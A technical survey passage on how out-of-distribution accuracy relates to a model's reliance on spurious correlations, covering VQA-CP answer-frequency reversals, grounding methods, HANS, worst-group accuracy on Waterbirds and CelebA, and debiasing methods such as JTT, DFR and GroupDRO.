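### Extra features as stand-ins for hidden causes

Extra features can even reduce a model's dependence on a spurious correlation, which Reddy and colleagues argue is why models with all the features do well. In their explanation, a hidden variable influences both the inputs and the outcome, and differs between sources of data. For example, state policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps.

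They illustrate the problem with a simulation in which the outcome rises with an input X within every data source. The sources also differ in a hidden variable, and a model trained on their pooled data learns that the outcome falls as X rises, a reversal called Simpson's paradox. Adding a feature that does not cause the outcome but carries information about the hidden variable brings the model's predictions closer to the true relationship. The model then depends less on a misleading pattern, even though it uses one more non-causal feature. In the majority vote, by contrast, extra features raise accuracy while the model still depends entirely on spurious cues.

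It is less certain that hidden variables explain the results on real data. Reddy and colleagues infer their presence from differences across sources in the inputs, the outcomes and the relation between them, but these differences could have other causes. Their measure of how much the relation changes is also hard to interpret, because it is about 2 for seven of the eight datasets but cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome.

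A developer who has some labelled examples from the new source can compare models on them without first settling the causal question. Kostin and colleagues give the example of predicting skin cancer in a population with a different skin tone. One symptom changes with skin tone, but another may not, so the developer could train one model on the causes alone and another on the causes plus the second symptom, then compare them on the new patients. The number of labelled examples needed depends on how the models are compared. The earlier figure of 1/Δ applies to Kostin and colleagues' procedure, whereas simple validation may need on the order of 1/Δ². If the models' errors differ by 0.05, that is 20 patients versus 400, ignoring constant factors.

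## Visual question answering: gains from reversed answer frequencies and from regularisation

A model can also raise its OOD score by using a spurious feature in reverse. If the common training answers are rare in the test set, a model that has learned which answers were common can do well by avoiding them. This happened in visual question answering, where models answer questions about images. In 2020, researchers found that much of the progress on the field's main OOD test had come from such reversals or from regularisation (training penalties that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely). Higher scores therefore did not necessarily mean that models had learned to use the images better.

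### The VQA-CP benchmark

Most systems choose from a list of a thousand or more candidate answers. In VQA v2, the most popular dataset, ten people answered each question, and a model's answer earns full credit if at least three of them gave it. The first few words of a question (its question type) often make the answer easy to guess. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) describes models that overwhelmingly answered "2" to "how many" questions and "white" to "what color is" questions. The question type is partly a core feature, since "how many" calls for a number. The spurious part is how often each number was the right answer in training.

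Agrawal and colleagues built VQA-CP (for "changing priors") to penalise this shortcut. Its second version, which most later work uses, divides the questions of VQA v2 differently:

1. Merge the training and validation questions.
2. Group the questions that have the same type and the same answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong together if both answers are "white".
3. Assign each group as a whole to either the training set or the test set, while keeping nearly all the words of the test questions in the training set too.

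The images come from the same source in both sets, but the answer frequencies for each question type differ. A rule that always gives the most common training answer for the question type scores 32.1% on VQA v2 and 8.8% on VQA-CP. Its VQA-CP score would be zero if annotators never disagreed. The best model Agrawal and colleagues tested fell from 59.7% to 36.3%, which is good evidence that it relied on answer frequencies.

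### A baseline that never sees the image

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* points out that the answer frequencies in VQA-CP's training and test sets are roughly inverse. To demonstrate the problem, the researchers built a baseline that ignores the image and uses only the question's type. It counts how often each answer occurs with each question type in training, inverts the counts, and draws an answer at random with the resulting probabilities.

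Suppose the answer is "no" for 80% of the training questions of one type and "yes" for the other 20%. The inverted weights are 1/0.8 and 1/0.2, or 1.25 and 5, so the baseline outputs "yes" 80% of the time. If the test frequencies are exactly reversed, it is right on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the test questions. Drawing answers with the original probabilities would give 32%.

On VQA-CP, the inverted baseline scores 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, higher than any published method in the comparison. It almost never answers an open-ended question correctly, so its overall score is only 31.81%. A second baseline takes an ordinary trained model and, at test time, uses its second-highest-scoring answer instead of its highest-scoring one. The ID scores in this table come from 8,000 questions held out of VQA-CP's training set.

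| | ID overall | ID yes/no | OOD overall | OOD yes/no | OOD number | OOD open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 37.62 | 70.10 | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 |
| Random answers, inverted | 24.35 | 55.36 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary model (UpDn) | 64.73 | 79.45 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 |
| UpDn, top answer ruled out | 30.90 | 44.12 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 |
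| UpDn, random-image penalty of 5 | 59.28 | 70.66 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 |
| UpDn, random-image penalty of 12 | 54.24 | 64.22 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 |
| LearnedMixin with its extra penalty | not given | not given | 52.01 | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 |

UpDn is a standard model from 2018 that represents an image as a set of detected objects. Ruling out its top answer raises its OOD accuracy on yes/no questions from 42.98% to 82.44% and lowers its ID accuracy on them from 79.45% to 44.12%. The change happens after training, so the model has learned nothing new about images. The scores before and after add up to about 125 on the OOD test and 124 on the ID test. These totals should be similar if the change merely swaps "yes" and "no". They exceed 100 probably because both answers earn credit when annotators disagree.

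The inverted baseline relies completely on the spurious feature, since its answer can change with the question type but never with the image. In the two-cue model, this corresponds to a negative weight on the background. The earlier rule that a higher score under a reversing shift means less reliance applies only to positive weights. With μ = 1 and a correlation that reverses from γ = 2 to γ = −2, a classifier that ignores the background scores 84.1% on both tests. A classifier with a weight of −2 relies on the background as much as the ERM classifier does, but with the opposite sign, and scores 98.7% on the OOD test and 9.0% on the ID test.

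### How tuning on the test set produces a reversal

Such a reversal can arise unintentionally. The random-image penalty in the table pairs each training question with an image from another question, then penalises the model for the probability it gives to the correct answer. Without the right image, the model should have no grounds for giving that answer.

For the question type where "no" is right 80% of the time, the average penalty on random images is 0.8 for a model that always says "no", 0.5 for one that gives both answers equal probability, and 0.2 for one that always says "yes". The penalty therefore favours the rare answer over an even split. The ordinary training loss on the real images has the opposite effect, and the developer has to choose how strong to make the penalty.

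VQA-CP has no official validation set, so nearly all researchers made such choices by looking at OOD test scores. Here, a strength of 5 is best for open-ended questions, but 12 is best for the overall score. Moving from 5 to 12 raises the overall OOD score by 4.2 points but lowers accuracy on open-ended questions by 1.8 points and ID accuracy by 5.0. A researcher who picks 12 gets the highest overall score in the table, perhaps without realising that the model now favours answers that were rare in training. Using the test score to decide when to stop training carries a similar risk. Since random answers can beat a trained model on some question types, a model may score best before it has learned much.

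Researchers usually checked ID performance, but they first retrained the model on VQA v2, where the problem is hard to see. VQA v2 pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers, which makes "yes" and "no" about equally common. Random answers score 65.6% on its yes/no questions, and inverted random answers 64.1%. On the held-out VQA-CP questions, the same baselines score 70.1% and 55.4%.

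### Training models to look at the right regions

Two other methods, HINT and SCR, are meant to improve a model's visual grounding, which means basing its answers on the relevant parts of the image. Both measure how sensitive an answer's probability is to small changes in each image region. HINT trains the model to rank the regions as people do. The human rankings come from an experiment in which people unblurred parts of an image to answer a question about it. SCR penalises the model if an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important region does, or if the region that most affects the correct answer affects a wrong answer even more.

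These methods had raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 8 to 10 points. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether better grounding was the reason. They trained models with the human importance scores, with the reverse of those scores (so that irrelevant regions counted as important), and with random scores. They also tried a penalty that uses no regions and trains the model to give every answer, even the correct one, a score of zero on a fixed 1% of the training questions. The results are averages of five runs.

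| | VQA-CP test | Yes/no | Open-ended | VQA-CP training set | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 | 84.0 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human-marked regions | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 | 73.9 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 | 71.2 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random regions | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 | 72.0 | 59.5 |
| SCR, human-marked regions | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 | 75.9 | 61.3 |
| SCR, irrelevant regions | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 | 75.7 | 59.1 |
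| SCR, random regions | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 | 70.0 | 61.4 |
| Zero-score penalty | 48.9 | 69.8 | 47.8 | 78.0 | 62.6 |

The choice of regions made almost no difference to the overall score. Even random regions that changed on every pass through the data gave the same gain. The versions of HINT also mostly got the same questions right and wrong. The version trained on human-marked regions matched each of the others in this way on 90% to 92% of test questions, and matched the original UpDn on 84%.

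Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to answer frequencies. "No" is more common than "yes" in VQA-CP's training set and less common in its test set. Any penalty that makes the model fit its training data less closely may therefore make it answer "no" less often. Almost all of the improvement was on yes/no questions. Accuracy hardly changed on number questions, many of which require the model to find and count objects. On VQA v2, where the training frequencies still help at test time, every version lowered accuracy.

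SCR did score higher on open-ended questions with human-marked regions (48.0%) than with random ones (45.1%), but the random version made up the difference on yes/no questions. The human-marked regions may therefore have helped somewhat, but Shrestha and colleagues tested only the differences in overall accuracy for statistical significance.

They also measured grounding directly. They counted a correct answer as properly grounded only if the region it was most sensitive to was among the three that people found most relevant. Only 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's were properly grounded. Training on irrelevant or random regions gave even lower percentages, so the human-marked regions improved grounding somewhat but not overall accuracy. The measure is imperfect because sensitivity to small changes may not capture how the model reached its answer.

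The inverted baseline exploits the answer frequencies, whereas HINT, SCR and the zero-score penalty may have reduced the model's reliance on them. If they did, it would be right to infer lower reliance from these methods' higher OOD accuracy, even though their developers were wrong about how they worked. But Shrestha and colleagues did not measure this reliance separately. A model could score 65% to 75% on yes/no questions either by ignoring the frequencies or by slightly favouring the rare answer. Separate yes/no scores on held-out training questions would help distinguish these two cases.

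### Controls and separate scores

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* recommends holding out 8,000 VQA-CP training questions and testing the same model, with the same settings, on these and on the OOD test. A model that reverses the answer frequencies will then show a large loss of ID accuracy. The paper also recommends focusing on open-ended questions, where a malfunctioning model is unlikely to guess correctly. Yes/no and number questions are so easy to exploit that a developer could use the inverted baseline for them and a real model for the rest, using a simple classifier that can tell these kinds of question apart more than 99% of the time.

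The gains are much smaller when researchers train and test on open-ended questions alone. The best setting of the random-image penalty raises OOD accuracy by 2.0 points and lowers ID accuracy by 2.3. An earlier method that trains on pairs of similar examples with different answers raises both OOD and ID accuracy by 1.4 points. A reversed or weakened shortcut would not easily explain both gains.

Shrestha and colleagues recommend repeating their test with irrelevant and random regions whenever researchers claim that a method improves grounding. They also want researchers to report training accuracy, since a model that has learned to use images should be able to do well on the test without getting much worse on its training data. They suggest using datasets of synthetic images, where the relevant regions are known for every question.

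### Benchmarks with several shortcuts

VQA-CP changes only the correlation between question type and answer. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) looked for shortcuts that combine words with objects in the image. They searched the VQA v2 training set for simple rules, such as answering "tennis" if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. That rule is right 98% of the time in training, but it fails when someone asks which sport people could play on the field in the background. The search found about 1.12 million rules, roughly 90% of which combine words and objects.

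Their benchmark, VQA-CE, splits the VQA v2 validation questions into 63,298 counterexamples, where every matching rule gives a wrong answer, and 147,681 easy questions, where at least one matching rule gives the right answer. They trained UpDn with several debiasing methods on VQA v2 and compared the results with scores on VQA-CP, where models train on VQA-CP's own training set.

| | VQA-CP | Counterexamples | Easy questions | Gap |
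|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.7 | 33.9 | 76.7 | 42.8 |
| RUBi | 44.2 | 32.3 | 75.0 | 42.8 |
| Zero-score penalty | 48.5 | 33.3 | 76.2 | 42.9 |
| LearnedMixin with its extra penalty | 52.1 | 34.3 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Random-image penalty | 55.4 | 34.4 | 76.2 | 41.8 |
| LearnedMixin with altered examples (CSS) | 59.0 | 34.4 | 62.1 | 27.7 |

Methods that gained 4 to 19 points on VQA-CP changed accuracy on the counterexamples by less than 2 points. The gap in the last column is a form of prediction bias. CSS reduces it by 15 points, but nearly all of that comes from lower accuracy on the easy questions. The comparison is a little unfair to the debiasing methods, since VQA v2's more balanced answers leave them less to correct, but it suggests that their large gains on VQA-CP depended on how that benchmark was built.

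*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) went further with VQA-VS, which has a separate OOD test set for each of nine shortcuts. The shortcuts involve question types, keywords, objects and combinations of these. Each test set contains questions whose answers are unusual for its shortcut, such as a rare colour for a particular keyword. The training set keeps its natural answer frequencies, so simply inverting them is less useful.

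LearnedMixin with its extra penalty scored 10.4 points above UpDn on VQA-CP but 1.0 point below it on average over the nine sets. It gained 0.9 points on the set for question types, the shortcut it was meant to counter, and lost accuracy on six of the nine sets. RUBi scored 5.5 points below its base model on the question-type set. LXMERT, which was pretrained on many images and texts without any debiasing, beat UpDn on all nine sets by 4 to 11 points. It also scored 7 points higher on the ID test, so general model quality could explain much of its advantage.

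Si and colleagues also found that tuning on test data changed whether SSL, a method that balances the training data, appeared to work. SSL beat UpDn by 0.24 points when they selected both models by their OOD test scores, but was 1.18 points worse when they used ID validation scores.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), who had earlier tested HINT and SCR, compared seven debiasing methods on GQA-OOD, a test of visual questions with rare answers, in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*. Ordinary training averaged 44.8% accuracy across groups of questions. The five methods that need labels for the spurious features scored between 24.1% and 39.3%, while the two that don't need them scored 45.1% and 46.9%. Deciding what to label is part of the difficulty, because the dataset has more than 100,000 combinations of answer and local question group.

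### Grounding methods that pass the random-cue test

Grounding can still help, despite the negative result for HINT and SCR. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) trained a model to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to be uncertain when given only unimportant regions, to ignore changes in those unimportant regions, and to rank regions as people do. This combination improved both ID and OOD accuracy, by up to 4.7 points on one OOD test of synthetic images. Random regions did not produce the same improvement, so the human annotations contributed.

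Ying and colleagues then tested whether measures of correct reasoning on ID data, such as accuracy with only the important regions visible, help predict which models will do well out of distribution. The measures predicted OOD accuracy no better than ID accuracy did. The measures may be poor, as Ying and colleagues suggest, or OOD accuracy may itself be a poor indicator of reasoning.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, identify another reason why grounding methods may have looked ineffective. The models receive a list of detected objects instead of the raw image, and the detector often misses or misnames what the question is about. If an object is missing from the input, a grounding method cannot teach the model to look at it. In the paper's experiments with GQA, a dataset of questions generated from descriptions of images, only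 30% of the training questions came with all the relevant information.

Reich and Schultz added the missing objects to the training data and tested on questions whose inputs were complete. VisFIS then raised OOD accuracy from 62.5% to 68.8%, compared with a rise from 55.9% to 57.6% when training used the detector's flawed output. HINT raised accuracy by 1.6 points, whereas it had lowered it by 1.1 with the flawed output. The methods gave no consistent benefit on a second dataset of human-written questions. That dataset's image annotations were much sparser, so it is unclear whether the methods or the data caused this result.

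### VQA-CP and newer models

Researchers still use VQA-CP to evaluate debiasing. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) calls the two versions of VQA-CP the main benchmarks for studying bias in VQA models. Scores on VQA-CP depend heavily on the training data. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022) found that pretrained models lost at least 22% when moving from VQA v2 to VQA-CP. But in *FRAMES-VQA* (2025), Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues trained a newer model, PaliGemma-3B, on VQA v2, and it scored 86.2% on VQA-CP's test questions and 86.3% on VQA v2.

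This near-equality doesn't show that PaliGemma ignores answer frequencies. PaliGemma wasn't trained on VQA-CP's training set, so the frequencies did not reverse between training and test. VQA-CP also takes its test questions from VQA v2's training and validation sets, so the model had probably seen many of them. PaliGemma's accuracy was 71.7% on the counterexamples of VQA-CE, which come only from the validation set. That is much higher than UpDn's 33.9%, but almost 15 points below PaliGemma's accuracy on VQA v2.

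Today's vision-language models can also answer many benchmark questions without the image. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models given only the text reach 66.7% accuracy on AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge. Some answers are easy to guess from the wording or the options, and others require only general knowledge. Lan and Walter (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, instead degraded images or covered parts of them. The models did use the images, but losing fine visual detail affected their predictions less than their benchmark accuracy would suggest. Sometimes the answer stayed the same while the model's support for it weakened.

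## Tests built to break one known spurious correlation

Better OOD accuracy is the strongest evidence of less reliance on a spurious feature when the test targets one known shortcut. These tests use examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so a model that follows it loses accuracy. A good test also avoids the problem with VQA-CP, where models can gain accuracy by using the shortcut in reverse.

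### HANS and word overlap

Natural language inference models often follow the word-overlap shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, point out that the training data encourage this. In MNLI, 2,158 pairs support the rule and only 261 contradict it. They built HANS to test three versions of the shortcut:

- **Word overlap:** the second sentence follows if all its words appear in the first. This fails on "The nurse paid the pilot" and "The pilot paid the nurse".
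- **Subsequence:** it follows if it is an unbroken stretch of the first. This fails on "The pilot near the nurse laughed" and "The nurse laughed".
- **Constituent:** it follows if it is a complete grammatical unit of the first. This fails on "If the nurse left, the pilot laughed" and "The nurse left".

HANS contains 10,000 sentence pairs for each version of the shortcut, which gives the right answer on half of them and the wrong answer on the other half. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, including BERT. All four were almost always right on pairs where the shortcut works, but they mostly scored below 10% where it fails, although guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap the subject and the object.

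Scores this far below chance are hard to explain by weak language skills alone, since a confused model would sometimes guess correctly. The difficulty of the examples doesn't explain them either. Crowdworkers scored 75% on the half where the shortcut works and 77% on the half where it fails, and three linguists averaged 97% overall.

The even split also fixes a weakness of ordinary test sets, where relying on a shortcut raises average accuracy if the shortcut is right more often than the model would be without it. On HANS the shortcut is right exactly half the time, so relying on it lowers the average accuracy of any model that would do better than chance without it.

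### Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA

The image tests Waterbirds and CelebA use worst-group accuracy instead. In Waterbirds the spurious feature is the background, and few training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA the usual task is to recognise blond hair, the spurious feature is gender, and blond men are rare.

Ordinary accuracy can point the other way. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) compares ERM on CelebA with Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a model, then trains again with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong:

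| | Average, groups as common as in training | Average, groups equally common | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.3% | 81.2% | 44.9% |
| JTT | 87.8% | 85.0% | 79.7% |

JTT loses 7.5 points on the first score and gains almost 35 on the last, so a developer who looked only at the usual average would reject it.

Accuracy on the training data does not show whether a model relies on a spurious correlation. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) reports that an ERM model classified every group of training images in Waterbirds perfectly, yet failed on new pictures of waterbirds on land. The model had presumably memorised the few training images that broke the correlation.

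Worst-group accuracy can also change because a method becomes more accurate on some groups and less accurate on others. Ravuru and Srivastava debiased models on CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, where mentions of groups such as Muslims or gay people are spurious cues for toxicity. One debiasing method reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.0% with cues found by their system, UNMASK, and 69.3% with cues from a simple word count. But the two versions' average accuracy over all 16 combinations of label and identity differed by less than half a percentage point. Compared with the average of three simpler ways of finding cues, the UNMASK version was more accurate on all eight non-toxic groups and less accurate on all eight toxic ones. Its lower worst-group accuracy therefore does not mean that it relied more on the identity cues.

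### What a gain establishes

The two-cue model shows why these scores are good evidence. Suppose that half the test pictures have γ = 2, so that the background helps, and half have γ = −2, so that it misleads. With a core ability of 1, the classifier's accuracy is:

| Weight on background | Helpful half | Misleading half | Average | Worse half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 50.0% | 73.2% | 50.0% |
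| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| −0.5 | 50.0% | 96.3% | 73.2% | 50.0% |

A classifier that predicts the opposite of what the background suggests would score highest on the misleading half of the test. But average accuracy and accuracy on the worse half are both highest when the classifier ignores the background.

Accuracy on the worse half can also rise because core ability improves. If core ability rises from 1 to 1.5 while the weight on the spurious feature stays at 0.5, this accuracy rises from 50.0% to 67.3%. A gain therefore shows that reliance fell only if core ability stayed about the same. Accuracy on ID data, or on the half where the spurious feature helps, can help check this.

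The level of the score is informative even without that condition. If a model's worst-group accuracy is 86%, the spurious feature can cause errors on at most 14% of the examples in any group. A low score doesn't rule out heavy reliance, but it doesn't prove it either, because the model may just be bad at the task.

The gain also must not come from learning the test itself. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the MNLI training data, using HANS's sentence patterns but different sentences. Most models then did very well on HANS, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. To find out what BERT had learned, they repeated the experiment but withheld some patterns from training.

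BERT did well on some withheld patterns, such as sentences that begin with an adverb. But when the first sentence was passive and the second did follow from it, BERT scored 0%. The added data still included many passive sentences where the second did not follow, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive means "does not follow". On a separate set of sentences with comparisons, which HANS does not contain, the extra training helped a lot with short sentences and a little with long ones. So some of the gain on HANS was a real improvement, and the rest was specific to its patterns.

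Model selection has a similar effect on worst-group accuracy. In one experiment on CelebA, Deng and colleagues used JTT with a strong additional penalty. Worst-group accuracy was 0% when they chose the stopping point by average accuracy and 73.9% when they chose it by worst-group accuracy. Each score is correct for its model, but a difference between two training methods could be due only to how the researchers chose when to stop training.

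### Reliance and accuracy in the same models

Ravuru and Srivastava measured reliance with the edited sentence pairs described earlier and tested their models on HANS. UNMASK first finds candidate shortcuts by having GPT-4o read small batches of training examples without their labels and propose surface patterns, each with a line of code that checks whether an example contains it. On MNLI this produced 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after UNMASK removed duplicates and candidates with faulty code. It then looked for patterns associated with a label in one part of the data, checked the associations in another part, and kept the ten patterns that scored highest on strength, frequency and precision.

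The edits confirmed that BERT uses nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. Removing an overlap of more than two words lowered BERT's predicted probability of entailment (the second sentence following from the first) by 15 points on average. Removing a negation lowered its predicted probability of a contradiction by 8 points. The pattern with the strongest association in the data was "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never", "none" or "no" in the second. The edits did not confirm that either model uses this pattern, but with only 27 edited pairs the test could easily have missed a real effect.

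None of the 13 patterns tested on film reviews passed. All were words of praise or criticism, which are arguably core features of the task. Debiasing a model against eight of them anyway left its OOD accuracy mostly flat or lower. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the discovery stages on data for evaluating reward models and found associations with length and formatting, but they did not test whether any reward model uses these.

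They then debiased BERT with deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer on data in which each pattern is equally common with every label, and with a variant that retrains the whole network. The table shows how much debiasing reduced the effect of removing a confirmed pattern, on average. The last column gives the lowest accuracy across combinations of label and negation in MNLI.

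| | Reduction in measured reliance | HANS | Worst group on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 52.4% | 62.1% |
| DFR, last layer | 62.3% | no gain | 37.9% |
| DFR, whole network | 61.9% | 56.8% | 68.6% |
| Product of experts | 51.7% | 63.8% | 71.3% |

A version of last-layer DFR that mixes in ordinary training examples cut reliance by 60.2%. Ravuru and Srivastava don't say which task their reliance figures come from. The results for product of experts vary widely between runs, as they do on HANS, which suggests that the task uses sentence pairs.

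Retraining the whole network and product of experts each reduced measured reliance and raised both accuracy scores. Last-layer DFR cut reliance as much as whole-network retraining did, but its accuracy fell by 24 points on the worst group and 3.4 points on MNLI overall. Product of experts had the largest accuracy gains and the smallest cut in reliance, although that cut had a standard deviation of 22.8 points across three runs, so it may not be smaller than the others.

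Last-layer DFR probably damaged core ability. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a single layer is not flexible enough to correct patterns spread across three labels. On CivilComments, a simpler task, last-layer DFR worked best, raising BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%.

The measure of reliance may also exaggerate the improvement. If removing a cue lowers a model's probability for "contradiction" from 95% to 80%, and retraining then makes the model less confident about everything, those probabilities might become 68% and 59%. The measured effect of the cue would shrink from 15 points to 9, even though its weight relative to the other evidence hadn't changed. The worst-group figures are also uncertain because that group has only 87 examples.

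### JTT on BERT and RoBERTa

JTT raised BERT's HANS score by 5.81 points and lowered RoBERTa's by 2.03. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't measure how it changed reliance, but the two halves of HANS give some indication. They report scores for the half where the shortcut fails and for HANS as a whole. The halves are equal in size, so the other half follows by subtraction:

| | Shortcut fails | Shortcut works (calculated) | HANS overall |
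|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ERM | 5.4% | 99.4% | 52.4% |
| BERT, JTT | 31.2% | 85.2% | 58.2% |
| RoBERTa, ERM | 50.5% | 98.5% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa, JTT | 50.6% | 94.3% | 72.5% |

JTT raised BERT's accuracy by 26 points on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer and lowered it by 14 points where the shortcut gives the right one. Because these changes partly cancel, the overall gain understates how much less BERT followed the shortcut. Part of the change, though, may come from BERT answering "does not follow" more often in general.

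RoBERTa's accuracy did not change on the half where the shortcut fails. It fell only on the half where the shortcut works, which narrowed the gap between the halves from 48 points to 44. RoBERTa's lower score is therefore not evidence that it relied more on word overlap. These calculated figures are somewhat uncertain because they conflict with the paper's statement that accuracy on the half where the shortcut works stayed above 97% for every method except LEACE.

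The results for LEACE, which deletes the directions in the representation that correspond to the patterns, show why both halves matter. Of the methods tested on BERT, LEACE had the highest average score where the shortcut fails, about 40%. But its accuracy where the shortcut works fell to 72%, and its accuracy on MNLI dropped by about 15 points.

### Features that stay in the representation

A debiased model can keep a spurious feature in its internal representation and start using it again after retraining. Deng and colleagues tested this on CelebA. One of their methods was GroupDRO, which trains a model to reduce its error on whichever group currently has the highest error. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) applied GroupDRO to Waterbirds and CelebA.

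The researchers froze each trained network and fitted a new output layer on the original biased data. Separately, they continued training the whole network as usual for 30 more passes through the data. They also trained probes to read gender from the representation. Their own method, BFR, adds a training penalty on the distance between the average representations of men and women within each hair-colour class.

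| | Worst group, original model | New output layer, biased data | Continued ordinary training | Probe for gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.9% | 40.0% | 40.9% | 93.2% |
| GroupDRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 42.6% | 92.5% |
| GroupDRO with BFR | 88.0% | 64.1% | 44.4% | 72.2% |
| DFR | 80.6% | 42.2% | 43.7% | 91.9% |
| DFR with BFR | 81.9% | 44.4% | 63.5% | 67.5% |

With a new output layer, GroupDRO's network did barely better than the ordinary one. When Deng and colleagues instead trained the new layer on balanced data, all the networks, including the ordinary one, reached about 79% to 84%. The data used to train the output layer therefore mattered much more than the method used to train the rest of the network.

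The retained information does not count as reliance under the definition used here. GroupDRO's original classifier was right on at least 86.3% of every group, so gender could mislead it on at most 13.7% of any group. Deng and colleagues also write that neither the new layer's failure nor the probe's success establishes that the original classifier uses gender. The loss could also be partly due to differences in how they trained the new layer.

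A developer who downloads a "debiased" network and adapts it to new, biased data could therefore recreate the shortcut. BFR reduced this risk, but inconsistently. When it was added to GroupDRO, it helped with a new output layer but hardly at all when ordinary training continued. The pattern reversed when it was added to DFR, although results under continued training varied greatly between runs.

Removing the information can also make a network worse at other tasks. With BFR, a probe for lipstick on GroupDRO's network fell from 88.4% to 67.8%, because lipstick and gender are strongly correlated in CelebA. When Deng and colleagues reused the networks to detect smiling, BFR raised worst-group accuracy for GroupDRO but lowered it for JTT and two other methods.

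Mendelson and Belinkov found that debiasing often makes a spurious feature easier to read from a language model's representation. Some of that increase comes from training on the task, even without debiasing. Training BERT on natural language inference raised word overlap from 1.9 to 3.2 on their readability scale before any debiasing. Nine other properties, such as tense and sentence length, did not become much easier to read in debiased models, so the representations had not become more informative in general.

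The pattern has exceptions. On SNLI, confidence regularisation raised accuracy on examples where word overlap misleads from 48.4% to 62.0%, while readability fell slightly, from 4.6 to 4.2. For negation in MNLI, cues were more readable in some debiased models whose OOD accuracy had not improved. Mendelson and Belinkov also compute each correlation between readability and accuracy from only six to eight models. Their results are good evidence that OOD accuracy is a poor guide to what a representation contains, but weaker evidence that successful debiasing generally adds information about the bias.

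### Reliance that moves to another feature

A test that targets one shortcut cannot detect that a model has switched to another. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* likewise criticizes evaluations that check only for known shortcuts, because passing them does not show that the model now uses relevant features. Alavi credits a 2023 study by Li and colleagues with documenting this switching between shortcuts, known as the Whac-a-Mole effect.

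The MNLI training data allow such a switch. Of the 261 pairs that contradict the word-overlap rule, 133 have a negation in the first sentence and none in the second, like "I don't care" and "I care". Giving these pairs extra weight could teach a model to reason about meaning, but McCoy and colleagues point out that it could also teach the model to answer "contradiction" whenever only the first sentence has a negation. That rule would fit the 133 pairs equally well.

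Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, studied two shortcuts in images. They trained models on pictures of objects with natural backgrounds, with watermarks, or with both, then tested them on pictures with random backgrounds and watermarks. Models trained with only backgrounds did worst, those trained with only watermarks did best, and those trained with both fell in between. They infer that the watermark drew some reliance away from the background, and warn that removing a weak shortcut may therefore increase reliance on a stronger one. This is plausible, and it resembles the dilution that occurs when a model spreads its weight over several spurious features. But they inferred reliance from OOD accuracy, which is weaker evidence than a test that edits each feature separately.

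Changes in a model's reliance on different shortcuts can also cancel out. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, 2025) trained student models to imitate debiased teachers, using eight debiasing methods as well as ERM. Overall robustness could stay about the same while robustness to individual biases changed considerably. On text, larger students sometimes became more vulnerable to some biases and less vulnerable to others.

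Imitation also raised ID accuracy compared with training the same model directly, but on text, OOD accuracy changed by no more than about a point. Utama and colleagues had found a larger gain on HANS when BERT learned from its own probabilities, so the benefits of distillation seem to depend on the test and the method.

### Broad gains and single-cue tests

A model that does better on many kinds of new data may not do better on a test of one particular shortcut. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, RoBERTa, which had more pretraining data than BERT, scored 74.5% on HANS, while BERT scored 52.4%. RoBERTa was also more accurate on SNLI, an OOD test for both models. But its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was lower, at 55.7% compared with 59.0% for BERT. Better pretraining seems to have reduced reliance on word overlap but not on the link between identity terms and toxicity.

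CLIP, the network trained on pictures and captions, is known for high accuracy on varied images. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested a version trained on 400 million pairs on Waterbirds:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

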